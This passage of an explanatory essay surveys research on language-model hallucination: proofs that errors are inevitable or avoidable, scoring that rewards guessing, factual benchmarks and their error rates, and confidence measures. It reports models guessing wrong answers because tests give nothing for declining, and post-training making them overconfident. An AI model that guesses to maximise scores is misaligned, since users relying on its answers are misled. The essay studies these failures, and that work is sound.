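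For example, when a person's birthday is missing from the training data, a calibrated model still gives a date, because texts about people's birthdays usually do. With no information favoring any particular date, the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365. It therefore gives a wrong date 364 times out of 365, even though it is well calibrated.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve this. The algorithm in the supplementary proofs declines to answer at exactly the rate found in the training distribution, and otherwise guesses at random on any question it has not seen answered. A model can learn from the training text how often its writers declined to answer, but not which facts the model itself has failed to learn.

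A model can avoid the bound by giving up this kind of calibration. If it answers "I don't know" to every question about an unfamiliar birthday, its output no longer resembles the training text, so δ is large and the theorem sets no useful minimum on its errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, though its stated confidence could still match its accuracy. The preprint reproduces charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

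For this reason, the 20% in the birthday example is not a forecast for any chatbot on the market. Developers change a pretrained model before they release it, and many connect it to a search engine. The theorem explains where the errors come from, but measuring how many remain in a finished product requires testing it.

### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it lacks the relevant fact, and to some extent it has. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being correct, giving it earns an expected 0.6 points, while declining earns 0. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible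 answers, some guess always has a higher expected score than declining.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests that prominent leaderboards used to rank models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses other models to grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, declining to answer might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair response containing hallucinations might earn 5 or 6.

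Results from two OpenAI models show how this distorts a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, with 20.6% of the questions answered correctly against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the rest.

When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of questions correctly and o4-mini answered 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose to 76.7%, so roughly nine in ten of its additional guesses were wrong, which suggests that it had mostly been right to decline.

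This argument proves that ordinary scoring favours guessing. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination results from the scoring, because Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under different scoring rules and compare the results. OpenAI writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Scoring affects them indirectly, because developers use test scores when they choose data, methods and models, and a technique that reduces errors but lowers the headline score is harder to adopt.

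### Telling the model what an error costs

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining earns 0. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L).

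| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score of an answer at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −3.0 |

Earlier researchers had added penalties for wrong answers to tests of language models, but they usually applied them afterwards without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. They also want developers to add such rules to the main tests instead of creating more specialised hallucination tests, because the many accuracy scores on a leaderboard would outweigh the results of the specialised tests. The size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary, since some errors do more harm than others. Inventing a lift's weight limit, for example, is worse than inventing an acronym's meaning. But if the question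 states the penalty, a good model can adapt to it, so developers don't need to agree on a single figure.

In February 2026, they tested this idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, asking whether a simple technique for reducing hallucination would look worthwhile under each kind of scoring. In this technique, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and if not, it declines. The table shows each result without the check and then with it. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores, because a score with a penalty of 1 is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

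| Model | Correct, rubric unstated | Wrong, rubric unstated | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

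With no rubric, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rubric in the question, the check raised every model's score, including at penalties of 3 and 9.

Declining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so at a penalty of 0 the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The improvement there shows that a second attempt helps, but it doesn't measure the effect of declining. Much of the original check's benefit comes from having a penalty at all. With a penalty of 1, the check also raised the score when the question didn't mention the penalty (from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini 3 Pro).

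When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty, models declined to answer more often as the required confidence rose, in all but one comparison. But they did not decline often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they question a chatbot. Tests without a rubric are closer to ordinary use in this respect, and could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. A model might learn to be careful only when a question mentions penalties. The scheme also treats every response as right, wrong or a refusal, so it has no category for a hedged answer such as "probably 1912, but check".

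### A proof that no model can be right about everything

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that hallucination cannot be eliminated, whatever the training and scoring. The paper defines a language model as any computable function that takes a string of text and always returns another. It also represents the truth as a function, f, which gives the one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of f for at least one input.

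The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models in some class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the truth so that the correct answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ differs from h₁'s answer, and so on down the list. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question sᵢ instead differs from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

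This argument applies to any class of models that a computer program could list, and to any single computable model. More data, a larger network or a better prompt would not change this, since each produces another model of the same kind. A model also cannot remove all its hallucinations by checking its own work, although Xu and colleagues accept that such checks can reduce them.

Xu and colleagues construct the truth in their proof to contradict the models, and the proof gives no reason to think that birthdays or case law behave this way. They apply the result to real systems by arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. This is the weakest step, because a model can fail in some conceivable world and still correctly answer every question that people ask in this one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the proof and calls hallucination inevitable in open-ended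 domains, but notes that the argument must assume a truth that can be defined outside the set of models.

Xu and colleagues come closer to real tasks when they consider computing time. There are more than a million 20-character strings that use only two letters, and each additional character doubles the number. No model whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question can list them all once the strings are long enough. This limit is real, but it does little to explain why a chatbot invents a dissertation title.

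They also describe what their theorem doesn't cover. A model that declines every question never hallucinates, and a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. The theorem for individual models doesn't apply to systems that use a search engine, a database or other tools, because these systems receive information about the truth from outside their training examples. The proof fixes the model and then chooses a truth that contradicts it. This doesn't work if the system can look up the truth, because its answers then change when the truth does. Xu and colleagues think such aids could be effective, but leave open how well they work at scale. They hold that nobody should use a language model for safety-critical decisions without such aids.

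In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the proof and strengthen it by showing that there can be a single set of correct answers that no computable model can match. But they object that the number of questions a model gets wrong matters less than the probability that someone asks one of them. That probability can be tiny even if there are infinitely many such questions. Suppose one draws a whole number at random, getting 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 3 with probability ⅛, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are larger than 20, but the chance of drawing any of them is less than one in a million.

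They then prove that, whatever the correct answers are and however the questions are distributed, enough training data can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. The data must consist of acceptable answers to questions drawn from the same distribution as users' questions. The proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which returns the stored answer to any question in its training data and an empty string for any other question. With enough data, the training set will include nearly every question users are likely to ask.

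The amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend the program, and they show that no method can do much better without stronger assumptions about language. Their result means that the diagonal argument doesn't explain hallucination in practice. If a real model hallucinates too often, the cause is its data or its algorithm. The result is compatible with Theorem 3, because the singleton rate also falls towards zero as the data come to cover every question.

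### Validity against breadth

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which a "language" is an infinite set of strings, which could stand for all the valid statements on some subject. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the generator must produce a new string. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to the language.

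Their main result, as *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) restates it, is that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list of languages, every choice from the list and every order of presentation. This is surprising because, as *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) recounts, E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can always work out which language the adversary picked, even for some simple families of languages. Together, the two results show that a generator can learn to avoid errors without learning exactly what is valid.

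It does this by keeping a chain of candidate languages that fit all the strings so far, each contained in the one before, and generating from one far down the chain, as *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes. Suppose the strings so far are 8, 24 and 40, and the candidates are the even numbers, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 8. A generator that produces only multiples of 8 will be right whichever candidate is the true language. But if the true language is the even numbers, it leaves out most of them.

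*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between validity and breadth, and reports that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether it was unavoidable. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas showed that it is unavoidable for a large family of language models. If such a model generalises beyond its training data, it either produces some invalid text or fails to produce the full range of valid text, which is known as mode collapse. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) adds that the trade-off comes in degrees. For every hallucination rate, there is a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate at that rate but not at a lower one, and the same holds for combinations of hallucination rate and breadth. It is still an open question when an algorithm can gain breadth by accepting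 more errors.

These results assume that the generator is trained only on valid examples and gets no feedback on its errors. In practice, developers do give such feedback. The OpenAI preprint cites a 2018 algorithm by Hanneke and colleagues that can ask a human or another judge whether a text is valid. It minimises hallucination with a reasonable amount of data, but takes too much computing time to be practical. The impossibility also applies to systems that must cover everything valid, and many useful systems don't have to. For example, a legal research tool could be restricted to naming cases in its database. It would never invent a case, but it might misdescribe a real one, and it would miss any decision not in the database.

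### Exchanging errors for "I don't know"

Declining to answer is another way to give up breadth, and it is the basis of OpenAI's claim that hallucinations are not inevitable. The preprint describes a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates if its database is correct. Xu and colleagues concede that a model can avoid errors by not answering. The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as a language model. OpenAI's reply concerns systems that may refuse to answer, whereas the inevitability proofs concern general problem solvers that must eventually answer unfamiliar questions on their own.

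Search reduces the number of questions a system must refuse. If one obituary gives a date of death that the model never learned, a search engine may find it. But some facts, such as unlisted birthdays, are not available anywhere, and a search can fail to find what exists. If the scoring gives no credit for "I don't know", a model with search still scores higher by guessing in these cases. It can also make mistakes that search would not prevent, such as miscounting letters or misreporting a document it has found.

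Refusing to answer also has drawbacks. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini on SimpleQA, but it declined 63.2% of the questions. With the consistency check and no stated rubric, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 10 fewer correct answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That tradeoff suits someone checking a drug dose, but perhaps not someone trying to remember the name of a film.

Declining to answer loses the fewest correct answers when the model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. OpenAI argues that this takes much less computing power than answering correctly, and that it may be easier for a small model. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

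## The view that trust should follow measured error rates

Theory explains why language models make things up, but only testing can show how often a finished product does it. According to one view, people should trust a model's answers to the extent that it has been right on questions of the same kind in such tests, and they don't need to know how it produces those answers.

People already trust drugs and instruments on this basis. A patient can reasonably take a painkiller without knowing its chemistry, and a nurse can reasonably read a digital thermometer without knowing how it works, because other people have tested both and recorded how often they fail. Anyone who insisted on understanding the mechanism first would have to do without much of medicine. A good test record is also better evidence than a convincing mechanism, since a treatment can have such a mechanism and still not work.

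### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers argued that trust in computer simulations should follow measured error rates before chatbots raised the same problem. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's term "epistemic opacity". They take a process to be opaque to someone who doesn't have access to all the steps that would justify its result and can't survey them. A weather simulation may discard its intermediate numbers faster than anyone can read them, and a full printout would take longer than a lifetime to check. If justified belief required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe the results of most simulations.

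Their solution, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In the adapted version, a person is justified in believing a statement about a simulation's results if the belief comes from a reliable simulation, which doesn't have to be infallible. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. Unlike a lucky cup from a bad machine, a good cup from a reliable one makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, provided the same machine is still there.

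Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability, and these carry over to language models unevenly:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations behind it, and nobody has equations whose solution is a true answer to any question. Validation compares results with the real world, which is what a factual benchmark does.
- Robustness analysis. Scientists build several different models of a system and look for results that all of them share. Asking three chatbots what PGGB stands for is a crude version, but language models learn from much the same text, so their agreement proves less than agreement between independently built simulations.
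- A history of successes and failures. Language models have one, although each version's history is short.
- Expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak by itself, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek also require the checks to be reliable. If a simulation starts from random numbers and the generator produces numbers that aren't random, nobody should trust the result, however good the rest of the program is. Goldman's theory doesn't include this requirement. They add it because scientists argue about whether their methods of checking are reliable, though they admit they can't say where the chain of checks ends.

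*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. It treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, not merely as a track record. Researchers establish this propensity through technical performance, scientific practice and the judgement of a competent community. Durán compares this to a microscope, which scientists trust because of the laws of optics used to build and calibrate it, the user's knowledge, and other scientists' ability to accept or reject what the user reports.

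To show why accuracy isn't enough, Durán describes a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It was right about 95% of the time on more than 1,850 photographs. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán holds that Wu and Zhang still weren't justified in believing that someone is a criminal from facial traits alone. He adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing the data and settings.

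This example causes some trouble for his own theory, because he defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time, and a network that is right 95% of the time meets that definition. He relies on the other indicators of reliability to exclude it, but he doesn't explain how an indicator confers reliability. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), in a summary of an earlier defence of the theory, likewise found the indicators "still quite unclear". A simpler answer is that the test only measured how well the network sorted one collection of photographs by whether the people in them were convicted or wanted. Durán doubts that it would do as well on a larger and more varied collection. An error rate supports only the claim that was tested, and only for cases like those in the test.

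### How testers count factual errors

Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a closely watched test of factual reliability. The launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), presents the test as a response to scoring that rewards guessing. Its questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. Models answer from what they learned in training, without a search engine.

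The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. As Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains, another AI model compares each reply with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. If C, W, P and N are the numbers of replies with each label, the three published measures are:

accuracy = C / (C + W + P + N)

hallucination rate = W / (W + P + N)

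net score = 100 × (C − W) / (C + W + P + N)

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, so on its own it is a poor guide to how many of the model's answers are false. A model that got 99 out of 100 questions right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The gap between those figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. Even a model that has learned very little can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly everything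 it hasn't learned.

Models have improved quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, only three had a net score above zero, and the highest accuracy was 39%. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 67.2% accuracy for Claude Fable 5.1 on the original questions. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5. However, the share of all questions that the model got wrong rose only from about 22% to 24%, and additional correct answers offset that increase, so the net score did not change.

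A very different model could have the same net score of about 43. A cautious model with a hallucination rate of 4%, like Gemini 4 Argon's, would get so few questions wrong that it would need to get only 46% right to reach that score. The table compares this imaginary model with Fable 5.1 on the original test and Fable 5.2 on v1.1.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Chance that a full answer is right |
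|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (original test) | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 43 | 74% |
| Cautious model (imaginary) | 45.6% | 2.2% | 52.2% | 43 | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 87% |

The last column leaves out partial answers and refusals, and is the figure that matters to someone who has just received an answer. About one in four of Fable 5.1's full answers is wrong, compared with one in twenty of the cautious model's. The cautious model is not necessarily better informed, because Fable 5.1 might be just as accurate on questions that both would answer. Fable 5.1 also answers many questions that the cautious model doesn't, and gets some of them wrong.

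The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. If mistakes count three times as much, Fable 5.1's score falls to −4, while the cautious model's falls only to 39. If mistakes don't count at all, Fable 5.1 wins by 67 to 46. No single ranking of which model to rely on therefore suits everyone. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a defence of computational reliabilism that is compatible with this, and notes that being justified in believing an output may not justify acting on it.

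### One model, several error rates

A model's error rate can change a great deal from one test to another, even when both tests appear to measure the same thing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test on which Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. On SimpleQA, where Kalai and colleagues found that both got 49% right, Artificial Analysis' formula gives hallucination rates of about 92% for Grok 4 and 86% for GPT-5. Grok 4 therefore had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 on the first test and a slightly higher one on the second. The questions, instructions and model settings all differed, and any of these could explain the change.

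The same tester can also get a different result by changing the questions. Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower on v1.1 than on the original test because v1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Tests of summarising measure a different skill. Vectara, a software company, gives each model the text of an article and asks it for a summary. A detector then scores the summary between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. The model hardly needs to remember anything, since the article contains the facts, and declining to answer makes little sense. The errors it can make are grounding errors. A model with a very good memory may even be at a disadvantage, because any true facts it adds count against it. A low rate on this test is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model will answer a question with no document attached.

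A model's error rate also depends on the length of the output being graded. AA-Omniscience grades one short answer at a time, whereas a summary contains many statements, and a single unsupported one can spoil it. If each statement has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a summary with 10 statements has a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and a report with 30 has a 26% chance. The same model could therefore have an error rate of 1%, 10% or 26%, depending on whether the tester counts statements, summaries or reports.

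A test made up of separate questions can't show how mistakes carry over in a conversation, where each reply builds on the earlier ones. If a model invents a court case and the user asks what the judge decided, the most natural continuation is to invent a judgment. The test also can't show when a follow-up question leads the model to correct itself.

### Whether the measurements are reliable

Durán and Formanek's demand that the checks be reliable applies to benchmarks as much as to random number generators. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an AI agent generated the benchmark's initial questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. This method can produce thousands of questions, but some were ambiguous or contained errors, which Artificial Analysis corrected for v1.1. When a question's reference answer is wrong, the benchmark counts a model that answers correctly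 as hallucinating.

The questions are also harder than those most people ask. Removing the easy ones helps to distinguish good models, but it raises the measured error rate above what a user with ordinary questions would experience. Other features of the test make the measured rate too low. For example, the test doesn't require long answers, where NIST expects more confabulation. Claude Fable 5.2 could therefore mislead its users more or less often than 12% of the time, depending on what they use it for.

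A common worry about published tests is contamination, in which a model has already seen the test questions in training. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private for this reason, and v1.1 leaves out the 600 it published with the original version. When v1.1 came out in October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its new public questions with their scores on the private ones. The average difference was 0.2 points, and the correlation was 0.991. This suggests that the public questions are representative of the private ones, but it is weaker evidence against contamination, because models trained before the new questions were public had little chance to memorise them. The comparison will be more useful for newer models. If they do better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination is the likely reason.

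Grading errors matter most for the most careful models. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis moved several of its tests to a new grading model, chosen for its strong agreement with human judgement. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that most models' scores on its overall index, which combines many tests, changed by less than a point, and none by more than 2.7 points. But two graders can agree and both be wrong, and a small change on the index could hide a larger one on a single measure. On a test with 3,000 questions, the cautious model in the table would give about 65 wrong answers and Fable 5.1 about 714. If the grader marked 30 of each model's correct answers as wrong, the cautious model's error count would rise by nearly half and Fable 5.1's by 4%. The difference between hallucination rates of 4% and 5% may therefore be due to grading errors as much as to the models.

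Summaries are harder to grade, because the grader has to decide whether the source article supports every statement in the summary. Automatic detectors make many mistakes on difficult cases, such as a paraphrase that slightly strengthens a claim. Vectara's cut-off of 0.5 also reduces degrees of support to a yes or no.

It isn't always clear which model a published score measures. Anthropic's Fable models pass requests that trigger a safety filter to another of the company's models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the published score combines both models' answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The combined score is the right one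 for people who use the product with the same substitution switched on, because they also get answers from both models, but it is misleading for a developer who has switched it off.

### What an average says about one answer

Even a perfectly measured error rate is an average, but people have to decide whether to trust single answers. Suppose 87% of a model's answers are right. Every answer might have an 87% chance of being right. Or four fifths of the questions might be about well-known facts, which the model gets right 99% of the time, and the rest about obscure ones, which it gets right only 39% of the time. In the second case, someone who trusted every answer at 87% would not be distinguishing between reliable and unreliable answers, which Lee and See call poor resolution.

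Reliabilists can point out that medicine has the same problem. A doctor is right to prescribe a drug that helps 87% of patients if nothing better is available, even though it may do nothing for the patient being treated. This is a fair reply when the user knows only the average error rate, but users usually know more than that, since they can see what the question is about. Patients also often notice when a drug hasn't worked and can go back to the doctor, while someone who gets a false answer from a chatbot may never find out.

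The better reply is to measure reliability more narrowly. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which develops computational reliabilism, defines a process's reliability relative to a given task and the kinds of cases in which people use it for that task. A lawyer should then look at a model's score on legal questions instead of its overall score, which can change which model to choose. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis found that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. It advised people to choose a model for their use rather than take the overall leader.

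The intended use matters as much as the subject. According to *AA-Omniscience*, models that have learned less but rarely guess, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may be especially suited to systems that can pass a question on to an outside tool. A lawyer who wants documents drafted would learn much more from a test of that work than from a score for recalling legal facts. Artificial Analysis runs such a test, based on 120 private legal tasks from the company Harvey, in which a panel of three AI judges checks each finished document against its source documents. According to Artificial Analysis, work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

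Narrower testing raises what epistemologists call the generality problem. A model's answer about a contract case from the 1950s can be grouped with its answers to all questions, to legal questions, or to questions about obscure old cases, and its error rate may be different for each group. Computational reliabilism requires a reliable process but doesn't settle which description of the process to use. In practice, the best choice is usually the narrowest description for which enough test results exist.

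A benchmark often has few questions on each topic. The 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1 would come to about 71 per topic if spread evenly. If a model gets 10% of 71 questions wrong, its true error rate on that topic could plausibly be from 5% to 19%. Measuring rare errors takes far more testing. To be 95% sure that a chatbot invents a case in no more than one summary in ten thousand, a firm would have to check about 30,000 summaries and find no invented cases.

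The firm would also have to do this before the model changed. Goldman's espresso machine makes tomorrow's coffee more predictable only if the same machine is used tomorrow. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 by early December. Drugs and microscopes keep the same design for years, which gives people time to build a record. A law firm can run its own set of test questions on each new version, which would catch a large drop in reliability but not an error that happens once in ten thousand summaries.

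## The view that trust should follow the model's confidence

A lawyer can't use an average error rate to decide which of six citations to check. People have the same problem with human advisers and often manage well. A doctor who makes mistakes is still safe to consult if she says when she is unsure, because the patient can then get a test or a second opinion before acting. On this view, a language model can sometimes be wrong, as long as it gives an accurate signal of how likely each answer is to be right, so that people can act on the confident answers and check the doubtful ones.

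*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence drops on the answers it gets wrong, its users need to check only about a tenth of what it writes. If the other is equally confident about everything, its users must check every answer or accept one error in ten. Confidence that fell on the questions a model tends to get wrong would also ease the generality problem, because nobody would have to decide whether a 1950s contract case counts as a legal question or an obscure one.

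### Calibration and discrimination

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence departs from results. Testers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right.

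| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Share of answers | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.10, all of it from overconfidence in the upper bin.

A model's confidence can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If a model is right 70% of the time and attaches a confidence of 70% to every answer, its ECE is zero, but nobody can use that number to tell which answers are false.

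Such a model lacks discrimination, the tendency to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. The model that always gives 70% confidence scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie. The model in the table gave 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, which makes 9,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 2,800 of them and 4,500 are ties, so the AUROC is (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100, or about 0.55. The model's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which answers are wrong, even though its calibration error looks modest.

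The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21.

In a test on unsolved mathematics, a model's forecasts were poorly calibrated but still helped discriminate between the problems it settled and those it didn't. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least an even chance of settling, give a probability for each, and then try to settle them. Of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, it settled 9, or 10%,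 although its average forecast was 62%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51. But the AUROC, which measures discrimination, was 0.71, and the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more included 4 of the 9 successes.

A mathematician who took the percentages literally would have expected about 54 solutions. One who used them only to decide where to start would have had a success rate of 24% on the top 17 problems, against 7% on the rest. The model's Brier score was 0.35, while a model that said "10%" every time would have scored about 0.09 and been no help in choosing a problem. (These were forecasts of whether the model would find a solution, which is a harder thing to judge than whether a finished answer is right, and nine successes are few.)

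Developers can repair poor calibration more easily than poor discrimination. If tests show that a model's "90%" answers are right 70% of the time, software can display 70% instead. Rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC. It also requires test results on similar questions. Without those results, readers can't know how often "80%" answers are right, so confidence can refine measured error rates but can't replace them.

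### Token probabilities

The measure of confidence that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. This product is very small for long answers, so researchers usually take the geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens.

This number measures confidence in a wording, not in a fact. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris". It can give each wording a modest probability even if nearly all its probability goes to answers that name Paris.

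Post-training also distorts the probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 documented this, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same effect in newer models. The paper compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The average ECE was 0.06 after pretraining and 0.19 after post-training. It rose to 0.22 when the post-trained models received the questions in the chat format that the public uses. Accuracy improved by about five percentage points over the same steps.

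The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may behave differently. Their developers could answer this question by publishing calibration results, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the published reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, get around the wording problem by measuring how much the meaning of an answer changes when the model answers again. Their method has four steps:

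1. Sample ten answers to the same question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and another language model judges whether they do.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the probabilities aren't available, use the share of the ten answers that fall in each group.
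4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the share of group c.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If they split by meaning into groups of 5, 3 and 2, it is about 1.03, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, though any single reply would have sounded equally confident.

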